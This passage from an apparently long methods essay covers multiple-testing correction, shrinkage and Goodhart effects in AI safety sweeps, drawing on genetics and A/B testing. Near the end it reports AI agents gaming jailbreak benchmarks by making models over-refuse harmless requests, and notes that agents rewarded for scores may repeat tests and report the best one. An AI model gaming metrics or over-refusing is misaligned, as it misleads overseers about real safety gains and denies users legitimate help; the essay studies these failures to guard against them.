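The two-group calculation in the table assumes that every real candidate gains exactly 4 points. Other methods replace that assumption with weaker or different ones.

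*Normal–normal shrinkage* assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A candidate that measures $x$, with standard error $\sigma$, has an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\tau^2 x + \sigma^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The noisier the measurement, the closer the estimate moves to $\mu$. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case. A published study of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%, with a standard error of about 27 points. Effects of such changes are typically under 1%. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the formula shrinks the 55% to less than 0.1%. Three replications, each with about 2 to 3 million users, measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%.

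*Tweedie's formula* needs no assumption about the shape of the prior, only normal noise with a known standard error. If $m(x)$ is the density of all the measured gains and $g$ is the unknown prior, differentiating $m$ gives

$$m'(x) = \int g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta - x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_\sigma(x-\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Dividing both sides by $m(x)$ turns the right side into an average over the candidates that measured $x$, so

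$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] = x + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log m(x).$$

The correction depends only on how steeply the histogram falls. In the worked sweep, about 26 candidates have measured gains within half a point of 5, and about 7 within half a point of 7. The logarithm of the count therefore falls by about 0.65 per point around 6. Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = 4$ gives a correction of −2.6 points, which shrinks a gain of 6 points to 3.4, as in the table.

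Robbins published the formula in 1956, and Efron studied it as a remedy for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The formula is least reliable for the winner, because few candidates score that high. In the worked sweep, only about one candidate measures above 8.5 points, so the slope at 9 depends on the smooth curve that the experimenter fits to the histogram.

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) introduced *adaptive shrinkage*, which assumes that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so small effects are more common than large ones. The software fits this distribution, the prior, as a mixture of many distributions of different widths. It uses each candidate's estimate and standard error separately, so imprecise measurements don't obscure the precise ones. In Stephens's simulations, most of the nominal 95% bounds held 92% to 96% of the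 time, including for effects selected as significant. Coverage fell as low as 84% when the true effects were skewed and the fitted prior was symmetric.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth method, which is for product tests at Meta, where a few changes have unusually large effects. The method starts from normal–normal shrinkage around zero but uses each experiment's own result to widen its prior. It multiplies the measured gain $x$ by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $v = (x^2+\tau^2)/4$, so very large results hardly shrink.

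The next table applies each assumption to the worked sweep. In the single-peak column, 87% of candidates have no effect and the rest gain between 0 and 6 points, with every value in that range equally likely. This distribution has the same mean and variance as the true effects.

| Measured gain | Two groups (correct here) | Normal | Single peak | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
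| 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

The methods disagree most about the winner because few other candidates score that high, so its estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution. The hybrid method does badly here because no candidate truly gains more than 4 points. It did better on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. When the first run was used to predict the second run's results, the hybrid method's error was 21% smaller than that of the raw estimates, while ordinary normal shrinkage reduced the error by 12%.

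### Pooling within families

Agents tend to produce many variants of a few ideas, and a *hierarchical model* (or multilevel model) can use this. It gives each family of methods its own average effect and assumes these averages come from a common distribution. Each candidate's estimate shrinks towards its family's average, and each family's average shrinks towards the average of the whole sweep.

Suppose true gains within a family have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 2. A measured gain of 6 points shrinks to 3.6 in a family whose average gain is 3, and to 1.2 in a family whose average is zero.

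The model also has to account for noise that variants share. The average of a family of 50 variants has a standard error of 0.3 points if their noise is independent, but 1.4 points if their noise has a correlation of 0.5. A model that ignores this correlation will count the same chance error as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Recent evaluation studies use hierarchical models mostly to pool benchmark items or tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to reduce noise in a model's scores on tasks with few questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools the items within each combination of model and task, and warns that fine groups need more data while coarse ones can hide real differences. An experimenter who sorts methods into families faces the same tradeoff. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) comes closest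 to a sweep. It treats prompt templates as draws from a shared distribution to estimate, from few trials, how much performance varies between them.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't necessarily shrink estimates by much. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting Bayesian averages and intervals for language models. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a candidate that fails on 55 of 500 items has an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, compared with the observed 11.0%. That prior contains no information about the other candidates, so it offers almost no protection against the winner's curse.

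### Does shrinkage make correction unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good multilevel model usually removes the need for a separate correction. They think true effects are almost never exactly zero, so researchers should worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's sign wrong or badly overstating its size. A multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other. When the true effects are similar, it moves them a long way, and few differences remain significant.

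For a comparison between two candidates in the normal model, pooling multiplies the usual $z$-score by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}.$$

Given the spread of true effects in the worked sweep, the shrinkage factor is about 0.51, so an estimated difference of 3 standard errors shrinks to about 1.5.

Gelman and colleagues tested the idea with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They compared every pair of schools in each of 1,000 simulated studies.

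| True spread between schools | Method | Comparisons significant | Of those, correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Classical, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Classical, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the classical analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. The multilevel model had no extra information about the schools, so the pooling itself corrected for multiple testing.

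Stephens gives another reason to focus on signs. Data can't distinguish a candidate that does nothing from one with a tiny effect, so the null share is impossible to determine. The *local false sign rate*, which Stephens proposes, depends much less on that share. It is the probability of being wrong about whether an effect is positive or negative. If a candidate has a 95% chance of helping, a 3% chance of doing nothing and a 2% chance of doing harm, its local false sign rate is 5%.

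But this protection depends on the prior. If an experimenter assumes a base rate of 10% when it is really 1%, a candidate with $z = 3$ has a 64% chance of being null, not 14%. If the base rate is right but the true standard error is 4 points instead of 2, the chance is 77%. And if the incumbent's recorded score is too low, a normal model may estimate that the average candidate helps even when it doesn't.

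Pooling different kinds of candidates causes errors in both directions. Suppose half of the 1,000 candidates are prompt changes, of which 2% work, and half are training methods, of which 18% work. The pooled base rate is still 10%, so the model gives every candidate with $z = 3$ a 14% chance of being null. The correct probability is 47% for the prompt changes and 8% for the training methods.

A small sweep also gives little information about the spread of true effects. In the coaching study, the most likely value for the spread between schools was zero, and using that value would shrink all eight schools to the same estimate. Gelman and colleagues avoided this by averaging over the plausible values of the spread, but with only eight results, the estimates still depend partly on the model's assumptions.

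A Bayesian estimate also doesn't guarantee an error rate in every situation. Suppose an experimenter learns the prior from earlier sweeps like the one in the worked example, and accepts candidates with a local false discovery rate below 20%. If the agents have run out of good ideas and all 1,000 new candidates are null, the experimenter will still accept at least one candidate in about 93% of such sweeps. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would accept any in only 10% of them, if the tests are independent.

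Gelman and colleagues themselves say that FDR methods may make particular sense in fields like genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A large safety sweep on a mature incumbent looks more like that than like the eight schools example. It therefore seems better to use an error-controlling test to decide whether a candidate works, and shrinkage to estimate how well it works.

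Some researchers use the argument more loosely. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, cites it to justify making no correction, because the analysis includes random effects for participants and conclusions. Those random effects pool estimates across participants and across conclusions, but they don't shrink a comparison between groups unless that comparison also has a shared prior.

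### When the estimate survives selection

In the worked sweep, a candidate that measures 9 points has an expected true gain of 4.0 whether or not it won. If the candidates are independent, the others' scores determine whether 9 is enough to win, but they provide no further information about this candidate's true gain. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesian estimates need no adjustment for selection because they already take the observed data into account.

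Daniel Yekutieli argued that whether a shrunken estimate needs correcting for selection depends on how the selection happened, as García Rasines explains in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*. If each result comes with a newly drawn true effect, large true effects are more likely to be selected, which exactly offsets the effect of selection on the scores. If the true effect stays fixed while someone repeats the measurement until it looks good, there is no such offset and the estimate needs a correction.

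An agent that resubmits one model is in the second situation. Suppose it scores every candidate 20 times on fresh items and reports only the best result. A reported gain of 6 points would then come from a null candidate 81% of the time, compared with 14% if it scored each candidate once.

The estimates also fail if the experimenter learns the prior from a log that leaves out the losers, or if the agent has adapted its candidates to the test items, because the noise then no longer averages zero. Selecting on a metric outside the model causes a different error. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, experiments had to pass on two correlated metrics, but the analysis used only one. Ordinary shrinkage pulled the estimates down too far, probably because it ignored the evidence from the second metric.

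Even with the right prior, the guarantee holds on average over all candidates. García Rasines shows that 90% intervals can contain the true effect 90% of the time overall, but far less often for selected candidates with particular true effects.

### Adopting when the benefit exceeds the cost

Shrunken estimates can be used directly to decide which changes to adopt. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that, to maximize its total gain, a company should adopt every change whose expected true effect exceeds the cost of adopting it.

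In the worked sweep, if the side effects and upkeep of each adopted change are as bad as losing 1 point on the safety metric, the experimenter should adopt candidates that measure at least 3.1 points better. If they are as bad as losing 2 points, the threshold is 4.2, and for 3 points it is 5.3. Above 4 points, no score could justify adopting a candidate, because no candidate truly gains more than that.

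The thresholds behave differently when effects are *fat-tailed*, with most tiny and a few enormous. Azevedo and colleagues used a prior based on tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing. With no adoption cost, the company should adopt any change with a gain of at least 0.47 standard errors (a p-value of 0.32). A cost equal to a 0.01% improvement raises the threshold to 2.39 standard errors, but a cost five times as high raises it only to 3.61. Small gains shrink almost to nothing because they are probably luck, but very large ones are probably real and hardly shrink.

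### Many small tests or a few large ones

The distribution of true effects also determines how to divide a fixed number of test items. The table compares two cases, both with 500,000 item evaluations and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. In the first, one candidate in 10 gains 4 points, as in the worked sweep. In the second, one in 200 gains 15 points and the rest gain nothing.

| Candidates | Items each | 4-point improvements found | 15-point improvements found |
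|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 32 | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 250 | 3 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 100 | almost none | 11 |

When the gains are modest, a short test rarely gives enough evidence to change a decision, so it is better to test fewer candidates more thoroughly. Testing many candidates briefly works better when most of the value comes from rare, very large gains, because even a short test can detect them and trying more candidates finds more of them.

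*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a general theory. In a 2018 version of the paper, the best test size depends on whether the third moment of the prior, the average cubed effect, is finite. If it is finite, the first few users in a test add little, and a test has to reach a certain size to be worthwhile. If it is infinite, the first users are the most valuable, and many small tests are best.

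Azevedo and colleagues analysed about 1,505 Bing experiments and found tails so fat that the variance appeared to be infinite. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes their paper as saying that the top 2% of ideas had produced 74.8% of the historical gains. They concluded that Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users, were larger than necessary and that the company should try more ideas.

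Improvements on a safety benchmark can't have infinitely fat tails, because a model that fails on 20% of the items can improve by at most 20 points. Tests below some size are therefore always nearly useless. In the table, cutting the test from 250 items to 100 allows 3,000 more candidates but finds only about one more large improvement. The table also leaves out the compute needed to train those candidates.

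Short tests of many different ideas make sense while large gains are still available, as they were in the Anthropic study. Once the agents are refining a strong incumbent and the remaining gains are a few points each, longer tests of fewer candidates are a better use of the same budget.

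## What genetics and online product testing do

Geneticists and technology companies ran large sweeps long before AI agents did. Geneticists settled on a single, very strict p-value cutoff, 5×10⁻⁸, and they confirm findings in new groups of people. Companies that test changes to websites and apps use much looser cutoffs, partly because they can repeat a doubtful test on new users within weeks.

### Candidate genes

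In the 1990s and early 2000s, testing the whole genome was too expensive, so researchers tested *candidate genes*, chosen because they seemed biologically relevant to a disease. For depression, a popular choice was a gene that helps transport serotonin, a brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression and published more than 1,500 papers, but had few robust findings.

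Much larger samples later showed that most of the positive results were probably false. Geneticists tested the most-studied variant (a place where people's DNA differs) in each of 16 candidate genes against eight measures of depression, with 62,000 to 443,000 people per measure. Only one variant passed a cutoff of 0.05/16, and its effect was tiny. No combination of a variant with trauma or hardship passed either, although some researchers had suggested that the variants mattered only in people who had lived through such experiences.

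The original studies were far too small. Studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for combinations of genes and hardship had a median of 345 participants. The strongest single variant in a later study of 480,000 people changes the odds of depression by about 4%, and detecting it four times out of five takes about 34,000 people. Journals also favoured positive results: 96% of first reports found an effect, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

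The theories behind the candidate genes were reasonable but did little to identify genes that mattered. An agent's explanation of why a dataset should reduce deception likewise deserves little weight until candidates with such explanations have succeeded more often than those without. If a method fails overall and the agent then reports that it works on one kind of prompt, the experimenter should count that claim as a new hypothesis and test it separately.

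### Where 5×10⁻⁸ comes from

A *genome-wide association study* tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants for a link with one trait. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces the usual significance cutoff to a proposal that assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each. Testing both versions of every variant requires a million tests, so a Bonferroni correction at 5% gives a cutoff of 0.05/1,000,000, or 5×10⁻⁸.

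Those assumptions are now obsolete, but later estimates reached almost the same number by a different route. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant often predicts the next, and testing both is nearly the same as testing one. The HapMap project, which catalogued common variants, estimated that testing all of them in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to 150 independent tests. As *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* explains, the genome has about 3 billion letters, which gives

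$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} \times 150 = 900{,}000$$

independent tests, or roughly a million.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto measured the effect of correlation between tests. They took DNA data from about 3,000 British people, randomly labelled half of them "cases", and tested 359,491 variants for a link with the label. Because the labels were random, any link was due to chance. They repeated the labelling and testing 10,000 times, recording the smallest p-value each time. In 5% of the repeats, the smallest p-value was below 2.2×10⁻⁷, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for about 228,000 independent tests. Extrapolating to every common variant in the genome gave the equivalent of about 693,000 independent tests and a cutoff of 7.2×10⁻⁸.

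They also tried a formula that estimates the number of independent tests from the correlations alone. It gave 33,000 instead of 228,000, which would have made the cutoff almost seven times too lenient. Resampling the items is therefore safer than using such a formula in a safety sweep with many similar candidates.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used a different argument in 2007, which *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* describes. The consortium assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that a tested association was real, and a power of 50%. It wanted ten real discoveries for every false one, which requires a cutoff of

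$$\alpha = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{0.5}{10} = 5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The study reported 21 associations, and later research replicated virtually all of them.

This argument depends on how rare real effects are, not on how many tests one team runs. Dudbridge and Gusnanto similarly point out that if someone tests a single randomly chosen variant and gets a p-value of 0.05, Bonferroni requires no correction, but the finding is almost certainly false. They therefore recommend using a whole-genome cutoff even for studies that test only part of the genome.

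### Replication and pooled samples

After the candidate-gene failures, geneticists also had to agree on what counts as a replication, because without rules almost any follow-up could count as a success. A working group of two US research institutes proposed criteria in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007). According to summary slides from one of them, the National Human Genome Research Institute, the follow-up should find an effect of the same variant in the same direction, using a large enough sample from a similar population. The slides also warn against switching to a different trait, variant or statistical method.

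The criteria recommend a joint analysis of the original and new data, and research groups now routinely pool samples in large consortia. Some studies still hold out participants for replication. *The genetic landscape of human functional brain connectivity* found 208 links between DNA regions and brain connections, then tested them in 3,708 held-out people. To count as replicated, a link had to show an effect in the same direction as before and a p-value below 0.05/208, the same kind of correction as for a shortlist of safety candidates.

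### What the strict cutoff cost

Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, estimated how many real effects the cutoff misses. They applied several cutoffs to a study of height in 133,653 people, then checked the results against a later study of 693,529. They counted *loci*, groups of neighbouring, correlated variants.

| Rule | Loci the larger study confirmed | Loci it did not confirm | False share in simulations |
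|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 157 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 217 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% FDR | 351 | 2 | 6.8% |

Benjamini–Hochberg found more than twice as many confirmed loci as the standard cutoff. The larger study included everyone in the smaller one, so some chance findings may have carried over, and the simulated error rates are probably a better guide. Geneticists also recovered effects that the cutoff had missed by collecting more data. The larger height study found about 1,100 loci at 5×10⁻⁸. *Meta-analysis of GWAS of over 16,000 individuals with autism spectrum disorder* reports that 20 of 183 schizophrenia loci that had missed the cutoff passed it in a later, larger study.

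A looser cutoff is riskier in small studies. In simulations of body mass index by Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, the share of findings that were false at 5×10⁻⁷ was about 4% with 124,000 people, 16% with 20,000 and 45% with 9,000. Even at 5×10⁻⁸, it was 17% in the smallest study, which found only 0.2 real loci on average. Chen and colleagues recommend the strict cutoff when following up each locus is expensive, for example when it requires breeding animals, and a looser one when a few false leads do little harm.

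Geneticists are also revising the significance cutoff. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects* counted about 15 million independent variants and used a cutoff of 3×10⁻⁹. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced 7.5 million variants to 432,000 independent tests and used 1.2×10⁻⁷. Part of that 40-fold difference comes from how each study decided which variants were independent. Studies of many traits need stricter cutoffs, and *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* used 1.7×10⁻¹¹ for a dataset covering thousands of blood proteins.

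*Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals reveals rare non-coding single variant* set its significance cutoff without counting tests. The researchers generated 20 random traits, tested the whole genome against each, and used the smallest p-value from all 20 scans as the cutoff. Another random trait would have about a one-in-21 chance of producing a smaller p-value.

### Stopping when the result looks good

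In an online product test, or *A/B test*, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page. Results arrive continuously, so an experimenter can check every day and stop as soon as the new version is significantly better. Each check is another chance of a false positive. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

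In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) examined whether experimenters stopped tests because they had reached significance. They used 2,101 tests that began in April 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. Its dashboard showed each version's "chance to beat the baseline", and customers could stop a test at any time. Customers who ignored significance would have been no more likely to stop just above a significance threshold than just below it. Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of experimenters who got close to 90% confidence stopped because they had reached it, and that early stopping raised the false discovery rate among those tests from 33% to 42%. In a later version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, the estimates were 73% of experimenters and a rise from 33% to 40%.

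Most of these false discoveries would have happened even without early stopping, because about three quarters of the changes had no effect. The significance cutoff matters more than early stopping. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimated that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries, compared with 28% to 37% at the 10% level.

Early stopping isn't universal. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 tests by 242 companies on another platform and found essentially no sign of p-hacking, and simulations showed that its methods would have detected even a modest amount. It suggests that organisational learning and financial incentives may explain the difference from academic research, since a company gains nothing by shipping a useless change. An advertising agency testing its own campaign does gain from a positive result, as Berman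 and colleagues note, and so does an AI agent rewarded for its benchmark score.

An *always-valid p-value* lets the experimenter check at any time. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value ever falls to 0.05 or below is at most 5%. The experimenter can compute one by betting against the null hypothesis, as PACE does, and dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far. If the wealth has peaked at 40, the p-value is 0.025, and later losses don't raise it. This protection reduces power somewhat, as it did for PACE in the worked sweep.

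Optimizely introduced sequential testing in 2015 and advertises built-in FDR control for tests with several versions and metrics. This correction applies within each test, not across a company's separate tests. Optimizely explains in its documentation that many of the winners can be false even when the false positive rate is low, as happened in the worked sweep.

### Guardrails, repeat tests and holdbacks

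Product teams usually choose a *primary metric* before the test and use it to judge whether the change worked. *Guardrail metrics*, such as crashes or loading time, must not get worse. Teams use *diagnostic metrics* to help explain the result, but not to reclassify a failed change as a success.

Guardrails that raise fewer false alarms are also slower to detect real damage. Lindon (Netflix, 2026) describes *canary tests*, in which a company releases new software to a small random group of devices and cancels the release if performance drops. These tests can monitor hundreds of metrics, and with 300 metrics tested at the 0.05 level, a harmless release would set off 15 false alarms on average. Lindon recommends reducing them with e-BH, which suits metrics that are correlated in complicated ways.

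Non-inferiority tests are a better choice for a safety sweep. A candidate that does unacceptable damage on one metric can be adopted only if it passes that metric's own test, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other guardrails there are, so no further correction is necessary. But adding guardrails also means rejecting more good candidates. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails passes all ten only 35% of the time.

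Companies also repeat tests that show surprising wins. In 2024, Kohavi and Chen proposed a procedure that extends selected experiments, which reduces false positives and increases power while adding little to the average running time. A simple repeat also works well in the worked sweep. Of the 109 candidates that pass at 0.05, about 41 real and 2 null ones would pass again on 500 new items, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% finds only 20 real and 2 null ones. The repeat adds 11% to the number of item evaluations and requires a second set of items.

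After choosing a winner, some companies keep showing the old version to a small group of users. This *holdback* group shows whether the gain lasts and how large the combined effect of several changes is. A developer could do the same with a safety change, but users in the holdback would have weaker protection, and attackers might seek out the old model. Running both models privately on a sample of recent requests is safer, but it doesn't show how users would respond to the new one.

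### Agents that run product tests

AI agents can now take over more of this process. Lindon describes an agent that investigates a failed canary test by reading the changed code, guessing the cause, editing the code and running another canary. An agent could study users in the same way, using each result to choose the next experiment. Lindon warns that false discoveries would then "corrupt the trajectory of the research", because the agent would build new hypotheses on them.

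Lindon's solution combines always-valid tests within each experiment, e-BH across metrics and online FDR control across the agent's hypotheses. Lindon argues for this combination but reports no experiment showing how well it works. It also relies on each experiment collecting new data from users, which happens at Netflix but not with a safety benchmark. Repeating a win on new data helps even when nobody knows how many hypotheses the agent tried, although Lindon calls formal guarantees the only protection available.

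### What a safety sweep can borrow

| | Genome-wide studies | Product tests | Safety sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | fixed by the genome | people and agents keep adding them | agents add them after seeing scores |
| Data | new volunteers, or shared databases | new activity from users | a finite set of benchmark items |
| Replication | slow and expensive | usually quick | quick to run, but needs new items |
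| Outcome | the trait or disease itself | what users do | a score that stands in for behaviour in deployment |
| Share of real effects | assumed to be about 1 in 100,000 in 2007 | often 10% to 33% | from under 1% to a third or more |

The differences aren't absolute. Many genetic studies analyse the same volunteers, and product tests often share users (Zrnic, 2019, *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation*). The most common goal in the 2014 Optimizely data was any click on the page, only a rough measure of what a business wants.

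Geneticists can agree on one cutoff because they all search the same genome. Nobody can list every possible training method, so experimenters running a safety sweep have to count their own tests from the logs or use an online procedure. The replication criteria carry over more easily. Experimenters should confirm the same frozen candidate on the same metric, with the same grading method, and require a gain in the same direction. Testing the candidate on a different model is also useful, but failure there wouldn't show that the original result was false. The geneticists' preference for joint analysis carries over only if the agents didn't adapt their candidates to the original items.

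Product testing is a better guide than genetics for choosing the first cutoff. Geneticists have good reason to demand strong evidence at the start because new cohorts are slow to recruit. An experimenter who can retrain a model in 30 minutes and has plenty of unused items can start with a loose cutoff and repeat the tests that pass. If new items are scarce, for example because experts must write and grade them, the first cutoff has to be stricter.

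### Why not copy 5×10⁻⁸

The Wellcome Trust's reasoning also applies to a safety sweep, but it gives a much looser cutoff there than in genetics. With a base rate of 10% and the power available on 500 items, getting ten real discoveries for every false one requires a cutoff of about 0.0022, the same as Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. With a base rate of 1% and enough items for 50% power, the required cutoff is 0.0005, which is 10,000 times looser than 5×10⁻⁸.

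In the worked sweep, a cutoff of 5×10⁻⁸ requires a measured gain of 10.7 points, so about one real improvement would pass in every 23 sweeps of 1,000 candidates. Geneticists could tolerate such a strict cutoff because they went on to recruit hundreds of thousands of people, while many safety benchmarks have a few hundred items.

The strict cutoff also gives less protection than it seems to. If the true standard error is 4 points instead of the assumed 2, between three and four null candidates pass at 5×10⁻⁸, along with about five real ones. The filter that combined 100 useless rules in the earlier example would also pass.

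## When the metric improves and safety does not

A safety sweep scores candidates on a metric that stands in for the *target*, the behaviour in deployment that a developer wants to improve, whereas geneticists can test for links with the disease itself. Every procedure described so far concerns a candidate's expected score on the metric. A small p-value is strong evidence that this score rose, but it is evidence that the target improved only if the score and the target tend to improve together.

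Suppose that 40% of the candidates that truly improve the metric also improve the target, and that null candidates leave the target unchanged. In a list with an FDR of 10%, about 90% of the candidates truly improve the metric, and 40% of those, or about 36% of the list, also make the model safer. The table applies this calculation to the worked sweep, using the two-stage design that confirms 50 candidates on 4,000 fresh items.

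| Procedure | Candidates declared | Truly better on the metric | Truly safer if 40% carry over | Truly safer if 80% carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 0.05 cutoff | 109 | 59% | 23% | 47% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% FDR | 22 | 91% | 36% | 73% |
| Two stages, 5% FWER | 31 | nearly 100% | 40% | 80% |

Changing the cutoff or the number of items cannot raise the fourth column above 40%. After applying Benjamini–Hochberg, the experimenter would add only 4 percentage points to that column by removing the remaining false discoveries, but 37 by using a metric with twice the carry-over.

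### Two true effects per candidate

Carry-over is usually a matter of degree, so a more realistic model gives each candidate two true effects, a metric gain $m$ and a target gain $t$. Both are measured from the average candidate, in standard deviations, and have a correlation of $\rho$ across candidates. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the expected target gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid m] = \rho\,m.$$

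The experimenter sees only a noisy measurement $x$ of the metric gain. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derive how well such a measurement tracks the target. They were studying product tests in which the long-term outcome takes too long to measure. If the measurement has a standard error of $\sigma$ and true metric gains have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then

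$$\text{corr}(t, x) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}.$$

In the worked sweep, $\sigma$ is 2 points and $\tau$ is 1.2. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the correlation between the measured score and the target is 0.31 with 500 items, 0.46 with 2,000 and 0.56 with 10,000. Adding more items brings the correlation closer to 0.6 but cannot raise it above that.

A larger sweep widens the gap between the winner's metric gain and its target gain. The next table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed effects, no measurement noise and $\rho$ = 0.6.

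| Candidates | Winner's true metric gain | Its expected target gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

This resembles the winner's curse, but testing the winner on a holdout won't reveal it. The metric gain of 3.24 is real, so it will appear again on fresh items of the same kind. In this model, a larger sweep is still worth running because the winner's expected target gain keeps rising, but the developer will overestimate that gain by more as the sweep grows.

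### When more selection does harm

The normal model is a fairly favorable case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the metric as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the target and $\xi$ is an independent discrepancy, and study the candidates with the highest values of $M$. They show that the outcome depends on how often the metric is badly wrong.

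If the target and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between metric and target among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The result is worse if the target is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes very large discrepancies rare but not negligible. Selecting harder on the metric then improves the target at first but later makes it worse, until the selected candidates are no better than random ones. This happens because a candidate needs a huge discrepancy to get an extreme score, whatever its target value, so a good target value hardly improves its chance of being selected.

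A metric can improve without safety improving, even when the two are highly correlated overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose test underestimated how strongly past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the test score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

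Their theorems mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both distributions have light tails. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which selecting too hard still does harm.

A benchmark score has a maximum, so the discrepancy between the score and safety can't follow a power law indefinitely. But a few candidates that exploit the metric can do damage similar to that of a power-law tail.

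### Candidates that exploit the metric

Suppose ten of the 900 null candidates in the worked sweep instead exploit a flaw in the benchmark. Each truly cuts the measured failure rate by 12 points but makes the model no safer. The 100 real candidates still cut it by 4 points each, and in this example all of them also make the model safer.

| Cutoff | Exploiting candidates accepted | Useful candidates accepted | Null candidates accepted | Share of the list that exploits the metric |
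|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 64 | 45 | 8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% FDR | 10 | 25 | 3 | 26% |
| Bonferroni, 5% FWER | 10 | 3 | 0.04 | 77% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 7 | 0.04 | 0 | 99% |

Stricter tests make the list of passing candidates worse because candidates that exploit the metric have the largest real effects on it and so pass most easily. They don't count as false discoveries, so every procedure's guarantee still holds. The top exploiting candidate would score about 15 points better than the incumbent, compared with 9 for the best useful candidate. Shrinkage wouldn't remove this difference, since the gains in score are real.

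In the August 2026 Anthropic study, the simplest way to exploit the metric was to refuse more requests. In runs that optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, Chen and colleagues used a check to reject methods that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom on the HarmBench benchmark, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, a similar benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%.

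The larger run, on a 32-billion-parameter model, had the same pattern. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, and the best one that passed every check got 21.6. Every submission that scored between those two failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much higher score. The researchers had anticipated this exploit, but such a check can't catch exploits that nobody has anticipated.

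### Transfer in three Anthropic studies

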